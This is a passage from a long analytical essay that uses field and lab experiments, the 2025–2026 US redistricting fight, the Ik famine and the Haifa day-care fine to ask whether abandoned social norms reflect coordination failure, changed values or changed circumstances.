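| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

Donations were a third less common in public than in private among people who had heard of Clinton's win, but there was no clear gap among those who had heard of Trump's. Private donations were almost equally common in the two groups, so the news apparently changed what people were willing to show rather than what they thought about immigration. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of about six points between the groups in private donations, but their public donations differed by 13 points.

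Participants also guessed what share of Pittsburgh voters would agree with the founder. The average guess was 42.6% among those told of Clinton's win and 50.1% among those told of Trump's. Bursztyn and colleagues advise caution about these guesses because they asked for them after the donation, and people who have just donated may exaggerate how many others agree with them. Asking earlier might have influenced the donations. In a further experiment, they gave participants different information about how popular anti-Muslim views were locally, without mentioning either candidate's victory, and found a similar pattern.

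The comparison can't show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. An earlier online experiment supports the first interpretation. Just before the 2016 election, participants donated less often if they expected a surveyor to see their decision, and this gap disappeared in the week after Trump won. These results are all short-run, and the researchers accept that people who hear hostile views more often may eventually adopt them.

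Although private views seem to have been stable, this was not a coordination failure in the strict sense. About three in ten participants were willing to support the group in private, and they presumably did not miss the norm that had discouraged them from doing so openly. The researchers' model also has only one equilibrium, which shifts as people learn about one another's opinions. The test can therefore show that expectations changed conduct, but not that people would prefer the old norm.

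The test also doesn't suit norms such as honest trade. Traders who cheat because they expect their partners to cheat have the same reason to cheat when nobody is watching. It is more useful to compare how they treat partners they trust with how they treat partners they don't.

### What weaker punishment shows

In a second experiment, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin studied the people who judge a breach of the norm. They recruited 1,830 Americans who identified as Democrats and asked each to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had authorised the donation in Pittsburgh. The researchers told them who had won the election in the donor's area, without naming the area, and whether the donor had chosen in private or in public. They did not tell them that the donor had earned a dollar by agreeing.

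| Donor's area and choice | Average amount given to the donor | Democrats who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won, private | $0.78 | 18% |
| Clinton won, public | $0.81 | 21% |
| Trump won, private | $0.78 | 22% |
| Trump won, public | $0.88 | 8% |

The Democrats were more lenient only towards people who had donated publicly where Trump had won. The researchers' explanation resembles the model in which bystanders excuse a cheat who may not be a scoundrel. Where hostile views are popular, people may express them just to fit in, so a public donation is weaker evidence of what the donor thinks. The difference between $0.81 and $0.88 is borderline statistically significant, but the fall in the share who gave nothing is clear.

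The Democrats probably judged the donors too generously. Pittsburgh participants who had heard of Trump's win donated about as often in public as in private, which means few of them can have donated only to fit in. But the experiment still shows that people may punish a breach less without coming to approve of it.

### Paid guesses and corrected beliefs

Researchers can also ask people what they think and what they believe others think, and pay for accurate guesses. Guesses that are too pessimistic indicate pluralistic ignorance. If values have changed, the guesses should be about right, or too optimistic until people notice the change. Researchers can then correct wrong guesses and see whether people behave differently.

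*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) compared men's private views with their guesses about other men's views in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say. The participants were 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, who met in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many others in his session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%.

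The researchers showed half the men the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and got usable answers from 381.

| Outcome | Men not told the true figure | Men told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
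| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who had not overestimated support, and did not clearly change among those who had overestimated it. We would expect this pattern if mistaken beliefs had been holding the men back, although the contrast between the two groups is statistically uncertain.

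The true figure might also have persuaded some men that women should work, which would be a change of values. The researchers did not ask the men for their opinions again, but they found the same effect among those who had supported women's work from the start. The later results are harder to interpret, since some wives may have applied for jobs only because the service sent them vacancies.

In a separate experiment without the job-matching service, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The company told some of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. About 33% of these women chose the malls, compared with 18% in the comparison group.

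Most of these Saudis did not privately support the norm they were following, whereas in this kind of moral decline people abandon a norm they do support. The test is the same in both cases, but a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Cheating traders who learn that everyone would prefer an honest market may still expect others to cheat them tomorrow, and so keep cheating. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers and found that corrections usually improve people's beliefs, but that large changes in behaviour often appear only in studies that measure it immediately.

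Their review also found that people tend to think others share their own attitudes. In Riyadh, men who supported women working guessed that 18.7 of the other 29 men supported it, while opponents guessed 13.4. Pessimism about others can therefore result from changed values, if people who have stopped caring about a norm assume that everyone else has too.

### What happens when the shock ends

If a temporary change in circumstances ends a norm, what happens afterwards can help show why it ended. Suppose a bad harvest makes cheating more profitable for a year, and every trader gives short weight. If the traders were responding only to the harvest, they will become honest again when the bad year is over. If they also need confidence in one another, they will keep cheating, because a year of being cheated has undermined that confidence. This persistence is called hysteresis.

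A norm that fails to return may also have lost people's support during the bad year. Separating this explanation from a coordination failure requires changing people's expectations after the shock. Suppose the market closes for a month and reopens with a public pledge that leads traders to expect eight honest partners in ten. Traders whose reluctance to cheat is still 1.5 will deal honestly, and those whose reluctance has fallen to 0.5 will keep cheating. But a pledge can fail for other reasons, such as the inherited suspicion in Tirole's example.

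The time a group takes to recover can also be misleading. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* models a population whose members share a changing preference. If they care enough about conforming, they can remain stuck with a choice they no longer want. They abandon that choice much sooner if the population includes more anticonformists, who like to differ from the majority. A slow recovery may therefore mean only that a group has few anticonformists.

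### People who move between groups

People who move face new expectations but keep their old values, so a trader who leaves a market where cheating is common for an honest one can help distinguish the explanations. If the cheating came from a coordination failure, the trader should become honest after learning how people in the new market behave. If it came from a change of values, the trader should keep cheating. If the markets differ in their circumstances, such as how strict inspection is, the trader should become honest as soon as the inspectors are a threat.

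Learning takes time, though, and may take longer in one direction than the other. Suppose traders estimate honesty from all the partners they remember, and deal honestly only if more than two-thirds of them were honest. A trader from the cheating market remembers two honest partners in ten. Even if everyone in the new market is honest, this trader cheats until they have met fifteen new partners. A trader who moves the other way, remembering nine honest partners in ten, starts cheating after four partners in a row have cheated. A researcher who followed both traders for ten deals might conclude that bad values last longer than good ones, although the two traders have identical values.

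People also choose whether to move. Traders who hate cheating are more likely to leave a dishonest market, so their honesty elsewhere is weak evidence about those who stay. Workers whose employer transfers them without asking would provide better evidence.

### Do communities divide into two groups?

If coordination is strong, either nearly everyone in a community should follow a practice or almost no one should. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this prediction in Sudan in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*. Many development programmes assume that families there cut their daughters because other families expect it of a bride. In the simplest version of this theory, a family loses *c* by cutting and gains *b* from a marriage, and a marriage succeeds only between families with the same practice. If a share *q* of other families cut, cutting is worth *qb* − *c* and not cutting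 is worth (1 − *q*)*b*. The two are equal when *q* is (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*), which is 70% if *b* = 10 and *c* = 4. Every family ends up cutting if the share starts above this point, and none does if it starts below.

The researchers estimated cutting rates in 45 communities by combining girls' answers to doctors with photographs of their feet, since families apply henna when a girl is cut. The rates varied smoothly, and only one community was at an extreme, with 100%. A more elaborate model, which allowed communities to contain separate marriage pools with opposite norms, still predicted no stable mixture. Attitudes varied smoothly too. The scores of 2,260 adults on a test of unconscious associations formed a single peak instead of one for each norm.

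This is strong evidence that these families were not all caught in the same coordination trap. Coordination may still have mattered, because Efferson and colleagues found families in every community who would refuse to marry into a family with a different practice. People with varied thresholds can also influence one another and still settle at an intermediate level, such as about six offenders in a hundred in one of Granovetter's examples. Smooth variation is therefore strongest as evidence against coordination among people with similar values.

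### Does sudden change mean that values were stable?

It can be a mistake to blame expectations when a norm disappears within months, even though values usually change slowly. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) showed why in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, students were paired at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. One by one, students then began to earn more from green, until all of them did. Students who didn't match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger if more of the group was choosing the other colour. Everyone knew how the preferences would change.

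Let *g* be what a student gains by choosing the preferred colour and *m* the maximum penalty. The group tips when the share choosing green reaches

0.5 − 0.5*g*/*m*

A student who thinks that switching now would bring the change forward by *γ* rounds is willing to switch earlier, at a share of 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *γ*)*g*/*m*. When *g* is 14% of *m*, the tipping point is 43%, and a student will go first only if they expect this to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. When *g* is 40% of *m*, the tipping point is 30%, and one and a half rounds are enough.

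None of the six groups with a tipping point of 43% abandoned blue. The share choosing green in these groups never exceeded 20%, although nearly everyone eventually preferred green, according to a VoxEU article by the same researchers. In 11 of the 12 groups with a tipping point of 30% or 23%, blue held for a while and then collapsed.

Preferences in those 11 groups had been changing for many rounds before people's choices suddenly changed, but anyone who saw only the choices might have concluded that a rumour had shaken people's confidence. So neither a sudden change in conduct nor steady conduct, as in the six groups that stayed with blue, proves that values were stable. Those six groups were in a coordination failure, while people in the groups that abandoned blue got what they now wanted.

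The experiment set the students' preferences through payments, so it doesn't distinguish changed values from changed circumstances. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the payments could represent new information, migration or a new generation with different preferences. In each case, conduct could stay the same and then change abruptly.

In the same experiment, with the tipping point still at 43%, a poll in which students stated their preferred colour led five of six groups to abandon blue. The students already knew how preferences were changing, so the poll probably worked by making each of them expect the others to act. A change in behaviour after a poll therefore doesn't prove that people had been wrong about one another's values.

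### Why one result is rarely enough

Private conduct is an imperfect measure of values because people may follow a norm in private to preserve their opinion of themselves. Some Pittsburgh participants may have agreed with the anti-immigration group but refused to donate even anonymously because they had internalised the norm against it. An internalised norm can also weaken when people see others break it. In the charity experiment described earlier, people who saw others take money came to see taking it as less inappropriate, which could affect what they do when nobody is watching. A change in private conduct may therefore begin with a change in expectations.

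Stated values have the opposite weakness, since people can profess them without giving anything up, as when a voter tells a pollster that partisan redistricting is wrong. In Riyadh, 87% of men supported women's right to work outside the home, but even among those who learned this figure, only 32% gave up $5 to help their wives find a job. Some had good reasons, since about two-thirds said their wives already worked, mostly from home.

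The Saudi study used a national survey of about 1,500 men to check whether men were hiding their real views. Some reported how many of three statements they agreed with, and others did so for the same three plus one supporting women's work. Nobody had to reveal which statements they agreed with, but the difference between the two averages implied that 80% supported women's work. When the researchers asked directly, 82% said they did. So embarrassment was probably not distorting the answers, but an honest answer may still depend on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of Saudi students, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's work, but found markedly different patterns when the questions concerned the effects on the family.

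Even perfect records of conduct may fit several explanations. *Modelling social norms* describes a model of tipping in which customers dislike spending money, get moral satisfaction from tipping and dislike departing from the previous average. The best tip, as a percentage of the bill, is the previous average plus (*y* − *c*)/(2*A*), where *y* is the strength of the moral motive, *c* the size of the bill and *A* the strength of the pressure to conform. Tips stay the same when *y* equals *c*. If the two start equal and *A* is 5, a fall of 10 in *y* (a weaker conscience) and a rise of 10 in *c* (a more expensive meal) produce the same decline of one percentage point per period, which continues long after the original change.

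The tests are therefore most useful in combination. The predictions below assume that only one explanation applies.

| Test | Coordination failure | Changed values | Changed circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public conduct, where disapproval upholds the norm | Public conduct changes and private conduct does not | Both change | Both change, unless only the risk of detection has changed |
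| Paid guesses about others' values | Too pessimistic if there is pluralistic ignorance, otherwise accurate | Accurate, or too optimistic at first | Accurate |
| Correcting pessimistic beliefs | More people keep the norm, if they also expect others to act | Little effect | Little effect while circumstances stay the same |
| End of a temporary shock | No return until expectations improve | No return even then | Return without further help |
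| Moving to a group that keeps the norm | Movers adopt it as they learn what others do | Movers go on breaking it | Movers adopt it once they face the new incentives |
| Speed of the change | Sudden or gradual | Sudden or gradual | Sudden or gradual |

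## Was the end of restraint in American redistricting a coordination failure?

In 2025, American politicians gave up a restraint in redistricting that most voters in both parties say they want. States redraw the districts that elect the House of Representatives every ten years, after the census. A party that controls the process can gerrymander, or draw the lines to its own advantage. In an example from the polling firm YouGov, a mapmaker can take three districts that are each 60% Democratic and regroup the same voters into one district that is 90% Democratic and two that are 55% Republican.

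The restraint only limited how often parties redrew maps for their own advantage. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, estimates that gerrymandering won Republicans 23 House seats in 2024 and Democrats 7. But once a state had a map, its politicians usually left it alone until the next census. Pew Research Center found that from 1970 to 2024, only two states chose to redraw early for partisan advantage, Texas in 2003 and Georgia in 2005. The custom was not especially old, since states redrew their maps often in the 1800s and early 1900s, according to Michigan Public (2025).

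### From Texas to the 2026 elections

In the summer of 2025, President Donald Trump urged Republican states to redraw their maps to protect the party's 220-to-215 House majority. Texas went first, with a map meant to gain Republicans five seats. Democratic legislators left the state for two weeks to delay the vote, but the governor signed the map in August. California's Democrats responded with Proposition 50, a measure to replace an independent commission's map with one meant to gain them five seats. In November, 64% of voters approved it.

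Virginia's voters narrowly approved a map in April 2026 that could have given Democrats four more seats, but the state's Supreme Court threw out the result in May. The US Supreme Court had also weakened the Voting Rights Act, which had protected many districts with non-white majorities, and four Southern states quickly adopted new maps. By June, Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats and Democrats up to 6, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS.

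| What prompted the new map | States | Seats the party hoped to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's request | Texas, Missouri, North Carolina | Republicans 7 |
| The Texas map | California | Democrats 5 |
| A state constitution or court | Ohio, Utah | Republicans 2, Democrats 1 |
| The US Supreme Court's ruling | Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana, Alabama | Republicans 7 |

Missouri's map never came into use, and 62% of the state's voters rejected it in November 2026.

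Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats that month. ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026) reports that they were set to keep most of the 15 seats that Republicans had redrawn to win. Yet Rakich's *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (2026) estimates that Republicans still won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) found that only North Carolina's map hurt the party, and only barely. The new maps therefore fell far short of what Republicans wanted, but probably still gained them seats.

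### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose each party could gain five seats by redrawing its states' maps, but the money spent, displaced members and annoyed voters would be as bad for it as losing one seat at each election.

| Party's choice | Payoff if the other party holds back | Payoff if the other party redraws |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −5 |
| Redraw | 4 | −1 |

This is a social dilemma only because redrawing maps has a cost. *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (2024) treats redistricting as a zero-sum game in which each party draws the most favourable map the rules allow. If only seats mattered, one party's loss would always be the other's gain, and no redistricting war could leave both worse off.

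Because elections recur, the parties can keep a truce through the threat described earlier, to retaliate forever after a single breach. A party that breaks the truce gains 4 once and loses 1 at each election after that. If it gives each election a weight of *δ* relative to the one before, breaking the truce is worth 4 − *δ*/(1 − *δ*). This is negative when *δ* is above 0.8. At 0.9, for example, the party loses 5 overall. More generally, if redrawing gains *G* seats and costs *c*, the truce holds when

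*δ* ≥ 1 − *c*/*G*

Once the truce breaks, neither party can restore it alone, because a party that stops redrawing while the other continues sees its payoff fall from −1 to −5. Both would prefer the truce and could sustain it without any change in their preferences, so this would be a coordination failure.

The threat of retaliation works only if the other party can carry it out. If it can't, breaking the truce brings 4 at every election. A party with a *δ* of 0.9 will hold back only if it is at least 89% sure of retaliation. In 2025, Republicans had reason to be less sure than that. According to the Texas Tribune, independent commissions in Democratic states initially seemed likely to prevent retaliation. California's voters then set aside their commission's map before the next election, so Republicans didn't have a one-sided advantage for even one election.

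The temptation had also grown. Five more seats may let a party with a narrow majority keep control of the House, which makes them worth much more than usual. If *G* rises from 5 to 10 while the cost stays at 1, the *δ* needed to sustain a truce rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A truce between parties with a *δ* of 0.85 would then end, even though neither party cared less about fairness or trusted the other less.

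Whether a war leaves both parties worse off also depends on how evenly matched they are. In April 2026, Brookings estimated that Republicans could gain up to nine seats and Democrats up to ten. Subtracting the other party's gains, and 1 more for the harm of the war itself, would leave Republicans at −2 and Democrats at 0, so neither would have gained. By June, after the two court rulings, the figures were 16 and 6, which would put Republicans at +9 and Democrats at −11. A party that expects to win by this much has no reason to want a truce, however patient it is. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) calculated that, to win the House, Democrats needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 points under the old maps and by 4.9 under the new ones.

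### What voters said

YouGov surveyed 1,116 American adults in early August 2025, when the Texas map was only a proposal, and repeated the questions three weeks later, after the legislature had passed it.

| Opinion | 1–4 August | 22–24 August |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan gerrymandering should be illegal | 69% | 66% |
| It is unfair to draw districts that favour one party | 76% | 68% |
| … among Democrats | 82% | 84% |
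| … among Republicans | 72% | 57% |
| It is fair for other states to retaliate | 23% | 37% |
| … among Democrats | 27% | 50% |
| Democrats who would support their own state countering Texas | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans who would support their own state countering California | 33% | 40% |

Support for a ban on partisan gerrymandering changed by no more than the margin of error. In April 2026, YouGov found that 71% thought states should not be allowed to draw districts that intentionally favour one party, and only 7% thought they should. Meanwhile, many more people came to accept retaliation. If this was a coordination failure, voters still valued fair maps but no longer expected the other side to hold back.

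However, support for a ban is weak evidence of willingness to hold back, as was the traders' regret for their old market. What people want for their own state is better evidence. In early August, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans wanted their state's districts to favour neither party, while only about a quarter of each wanted them to favour their own party.

The rise in support for retaliation also supports the coordination reading less than it first appears to. YouGov asked whether, if one state redraws to favour a party, it is fair for others to redraw to favour the other party. People with fixed conditional preferences would have given the same answer before and after Texas acted, since the news changed only whether the condition was met. But the share of Democrats answering "fair" nearly doubled in three weeks. Some may not have thought seriously about retaliation until they faced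 a real case, or their party's leaders may have persuaded them. In either case, their stated standard changed along with their expectations.

Republican opinion is even harder to explain by expectations alone. The share calling gerrymandering unfair fell by 15 points, and the share calling it completely unfair fell from 55% to 37%. Each survey included roughly 350 Republicans, so a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The questions did not mention retaliation, and the Republicans' own party had just acted first. Most likely, some Republicans adjusted their standard to defend what their party had done.

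The adjustment may not have lasted. In early August, 57% of Republicans said that gerrymandering should be illegal, and in April 2026, 69% said that states should not be allowed to do it. Over the same period, the Democratic figure fell from 80% to 74%. The questions were worded differently, and by April California's map had given Republicans their own reason to object. In both parties, opposition to gerrymandering seems to depend partly on who has just benefited from it.

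### A poll that found more support

A poll by the firm Public First for the news site Politico seemed to contradict YouGov's findings. Among people planning to vote Democratic, 54% supported redrawing districts to gain an advantage over Republicans, and 53% of those planning to vote Republican supported redrawing them to gain an advantage over Democrats. Politico said in its headline that Americans back gerrymandering.

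In an opinion article, *Is Politico's Gerrymandering Poll and Analysis Misleading?*, McCormick objected that Public First had put this question only to each party's supporters. When Public First asked all 2,098 participants who should draw the maps, 38% chose a neutral process, 34% chose legislatures with voters' approval, and only 7% chose legislatures alone. The headline therefore claimed too much. But the poll still found majorities among partisans, whom politicians most need to please.

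Public First also asked everyone how a party should respond if the other gerrymandered first. About 48% said Democrats should redraw their own maps, either to cancel out the effect or gain an advantage, and 47% said the same of Republicans. In each case, roughly a third had no opinion. The polls differ mainly in that YouGov asked what kind of map people wanted and included a neutral option, while Public First asked partisans whether their side should try to win. Many people evidently want both neutral maps and a party that fights hard when maps aren't neutral.

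Voters' decisions fit this mixture. Californians approved a gerrymander presented as a response to Texas, and Missourians rejected one that would have helped the party that usually wins their state.

### Did politicians ever value restraint?

Politicians draw most maps, so voters' values could have stayed the same while restraint collapsed. There is some evidence that the parties never valued restraint for its own sake. Both gerrymandered after each census where they could, and Texas Republicans had already redrawn their state's map in 2003 without waiting for the next census. But according to MultiState, the Texas legislature had failed to agree on a map in 2001, so Republicans could at least present the 2003 map as completing that work.

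The 2003 case also shows that the threat of retaliation can't have been the only thing holding the parties back. In the model, one breach starts a war, but only Georgia followed Texas over the next two decades. Some states also had laws limiting mid-decade redistricting. The Congressional Research Service's *Mid-Decade Congressional Redistricting* notes that Tennessee law barred changes to districts between apportionments, which divide House seats among the states every ten years. Tennessee's Republicans nevertheless adopted a new map in May 2026.

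Still, some politicians in both parties refused to join in. Alabama Public Radio's *Republicans win the redistricting fight, now its up to voters to decide* (2026) reports that Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois rejected their parties' requests to redraw. Indiana's Republican-led Senate voted down a new map in December 2025 despite pressure from Trump, and the Democratic president of Maryland's Senate declined to pursue one. They may have valued restraint, or they may have feared that spreading their voters over more districts would endanger sitting members, a fear that proved justified in North Carolina.

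Axios' *I wish none of this had happened* (2026) reported in April that some Republicans wished their party had never started the redistricting war. NOTUS reports that Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman from California, considered moving to Texas or running in a district that leaned Democratic, then decided to retire. Both parties may therefore have ended up worse off, but regrets voiced when the war was going badly don't show that Republicans would have turned down the advantage they held by June.

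### How much each explanation covers

The seats each party hoped to gain give a rough measure of how much of the redrawing was retaliation. California's five are the clearest case of one side abandoning restraint because the other had, and they make up 23% of the 22 seats in play by June. Florida's four might also count, because its legislature acted about a week after Virginia's vote, although it had been waiting for the Supreme Court's ruling. If we include those and Virginia's four blocked seats, retaliation accounts for 13 of 26, or half. By this measure, changed expectations explain between roughly a quarter and a half of the redrawing.

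Changed circumstances explain most of the rest. Texas Republicans already accepted gerrymandering, and they acted because a tiny majority, a president's demand and apparently weak opponents made it attractive to move first, not because they had stopped trusting Democrats to hold back. The Supreme Court's ruling then increased what Southern Republicans could gain, and legal requirements forced new maps in Ohio and Utah. Changed values probably explain the least, since voters' standards shifted mostly after their politicians had acted, though the shift made it easier for both parties to continue.

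Since the November elections, the end of restraint has looked more like a coordination failure. Most Democrats that reporters spoke to said they would stop if Republicans did, according to Political Wire's *Redistricting War Cools After Midterms* (2026). National Journal's *A détente in the redistricting wars?* (2026) reports that Indiana's Republican governor told a newspaper that only an idiot would expect redistricting to return in the next session. The Democratic governors of New Jersey and Pennsylvania also have no plans to redraw their maps. Yet Maryland's voters have made it legally easier to draw a new map, Wisconsin's Democratic governor-elect has promised to sign one, and Mississippi's Republican governor said in May that a redraw was only a matter of time.

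The parties may also disagree about what a truce should preserve. If both stopped now, Republicans would keep both their new maps and their older gerrymanders. The New York Times analysis estimates that Democrats would have won nearly 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone if nonpartisan mapmakers had drawn the districts. A Wisconsin Democrat who wants to replace a Republican gerrymander might keep to a truce based on neutral maps, but has much less reason to accept one based on the present maps.

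## When do changed values or changed circumstances explain the loss better?

Changed circumstances did more than lost confidence to end the parties' restraint in the redistricting war. Such changes can also end much more basic norms. During a famine in the 1960s, people in the mountains of Uganda stopped sharing food, and an anthropologist who lived among them concluded that selfishness had become their culture.

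### A famine among the Ik

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied the Ik, a small group of farmers and hunter-gatherers, between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he called them "the loveless people". He described young children left to starve and people snatching food from the elderly, according to Scientific American's *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*. Turnbull thought the Ik had adapted their culture to scarcity, and he wanted the authorities to round them up and resettle them in groups of about ten so that the culture would disappear.

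Fifty years later, the anthropologist Cathryn Townsend lived with the Ik and saw households regularly giving one another food, clothing and money. The Ik had a saying that it is good to share, and many believed that earth spirits punish people who don't. In *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020) also measured generosity with dictator games, in which one person divides money with an anonymous recipient who has no say. They gave each of 120 adults about a day's wage to divide. Players of the plain version gave away 23% on average, compared with 35% across 17 similar studies of other societies. Players gave significantly more in a version that mentioned both the spirits and a recipient in need.

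The researchers calculated that a new study could be expected to find an average between 19% and 52%, so the Ik were not outliers. But that range is wide enough to include fairly stingy people, and only 30 people played each version. The everyday sharing that Townsend saw is better evidence that the Ik are no more selfish than anyone else.

Townsend and colleagues blame what Turnbull saw on the severe famine of 1965 and 1966. Sharing insures households against bad luck, but only if they aren't all unlucky at once. Suppose a household needs 6 sacks of grain to survive the dry season. In an ordinary year, one household has 10 sacks and its neighbour has 4, so a gift of 2 saves the neighbour and leaves the giver with 8. In a famine, both have 4, and both will starve unless one takes grain from the other. This would explain why sharing broke down in the famine, even though the Ik say they share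 more in the yearly hunger season, when some households still have food.

Sharing among the Ik returned after the famine, as we would expect if only circumstances had changed. A coordination failure should have outlasted the famine, especially if giving to the needy has the payoffs of a stag hunt, as Townsend and colleagues think. Perhaps the Ik stayed confident in one another because everyone could see why their neighbours had stopped giving. People who keep their last sack of food in a famine reveal little about what they will do in a normal year. This is plausible, but nobody measured what the Ik expected of one another at the time.

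Turnbull may also have exaggerated. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked among the Ik in 1983, found many errors in the book and sometimes felt he was dealing with "an entirely different people". Either the Ik had recovered within about 17 years, or they had less to recover from than Turnbull reported.

### A fine for late parents

In Haifa, by contrast, a norm did not return when the earlier circumstances did. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents arrived after the four o'clock closing time. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine without explanation. The averages below come from the study's weekly counts.

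| Period | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

One of several explanations Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and a centre might even have expelled their child. The fine suggested that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and parents still believed this after the fine was removed. If so, their view of their circumstances had changed while their values stayed the same.

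A second explanation is that the fine may have moved the centres from an equilibrium with few late parents to another with many. A parent who is the only one late keeps a teacher from going home, but a parent who joins several others causes hardly any extra trouble. The weekly counts make this explanation less convincing. The six centres already had 1.6 late arrivals a day before the fine, so a late parent was often not the only one, and the other four centres had about two a day without any upward trend. Even if the explanation is right, it describes a coordination failure only if the parents, and not just the teachers, would have preferred to return to the first equilibrium.

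The third explanation is that the fine changed what being late meant. Parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a favour that they shouldn't abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. Their values needn't have changed here either, because they could still think it wrong to exploit a favour but no longer see the extra time as one. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes this as the study's explanation, but Gneezy and Rustichini said they could refute neither it nor the account based on information.

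The information account seems slightly better because it explains why lateness stayed high without assuming, as the account based on meaning must, that people go on treating something as a commodity after it becomes free. Four weeks is also a short time for old habits to return. A centre could have tested the two accounts against each other by threatening to expel the children of persistent latecomers. If parents had learned from the fine that the centre was lenient, the threat should have made them punctual again.

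### How parents pass on their values

The Ik and the Haifa parents may have kept the same values. But values can change from one generation to the next, and a coordination failure that lasts long enough may itself change them, because parents consider how other people behave when deciding what to teach their children.

Economists usually model this with an assumption that Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, call imperfect empathy. Parents care about their children but judge their children's lives by their own values, so they try to pass those values on. If they fail, the child copies someone at random from the rest of society. Let *q* be the share of honest people and *d* the chance that honest parents succeed directly. Their child then turns out honest with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*. If dishonest parents succeed with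 probability *e*, the share of honest people changes in each generation by

*q*(1 − *q*)(*d* − *e*)

Bisin and Verdier show that neither honest nor dishonest people die out if parents try harder to pass on their values when those values are rarer. Suppose only 20% of people are honest. Honest parents can't rely on society to teach honesty, so they work at it and succeed half the time. Dishonest parents have little need to try and succeed 10% of the time. The share of honest people then rises to 26.4% in the next generation.

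*The Scope of Cooperation* (Tabellini, 2008) reaches the less reassuring result that parents who care about cooperation put less effort into teaching it when fewer people cooperate, because their children will have fewer opportunities to act on what they have learned. In the model, people feel less obliged to be honest with those socially distant from them, and "good" people extend their honesty further than others do. The example below simplifies this by treating all strangers alike.

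Suppose a trader gains an extra 1 by cheating an honest stranger, and loses 3 by dealing honestly with a cheat instead of cheating in return. Good traders value honest dealing at 2.3 for its own sake. Other traders value it at less than 1 and always cheat strangers. If a share *x* of strangers are honest, honesty costs 3 − 2*x* on average, so a good trader deals honestly only if *x* is above 35%.

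Good parents want good children only as far as it will affect how the children act. They gain 2.3 − (3 − 2*x*) from a child who deals honestly instead of cheating, and they weigh this against the effort of teaching. With a suitable cost of effort, their teaching raises the chance of a good child by 0.4 times the gain. Other parents make no effort, and 48% of children turn out good without any teaching. If *n* is the share of good traders in one generation and *f* is the effect of good parents' teaching, the share in the next generation is

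0.48 + *nf*

With 60% good traders, all of them honest, the gain is 0.5 and *f* is 0.2. The share of good traders in the next generation is 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 60%, so values don't change.

Suppose a rumour convinces everyone that strangers cheat, and parents expect this to last. Good traders start cheating too, so a good child would treat strangers the same way a bad one would. Parents then have no reason to teach honesty, and *f* falls to zero. Tabellini assumes that people always reach the most cooperative equilibrium open to them, so this case extends the model, but it needs no new assumption about parents.

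| Generation | How good traders treat strangers | Effect of good parents' teaching | Share of good traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rumour | Honestly | 20 points | 60% |
| First after it | They cheat | 0 | 48% |
| Second, if confidence returns | Honestly | 17 points | 56% |
| Third | Honestly | 19 points | 59% |

After one generation of mutual cheating, a change of expectations has become a change of values. It can still be reversed, because 48% is above the 35% needed for honest trade, but most of the recovery takes two more generations.

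The loss can become permanent if people vote on how strictly the courts punish cheating. Suppose good traders vote for strict courts and the others vote for lax ones, and lax courts would double both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated. Once good traders fall to 48%, lax courts win the vote. A good trader would then deal honestly only if about 93% of strangers did, which is impossible when fewer than half are good. As long as parents expect the courts to stay lax, they don't teach honesty, and the share of good traders stays at 48%. Tabellini finds that a society starting with poor values may have no other equilibrium.

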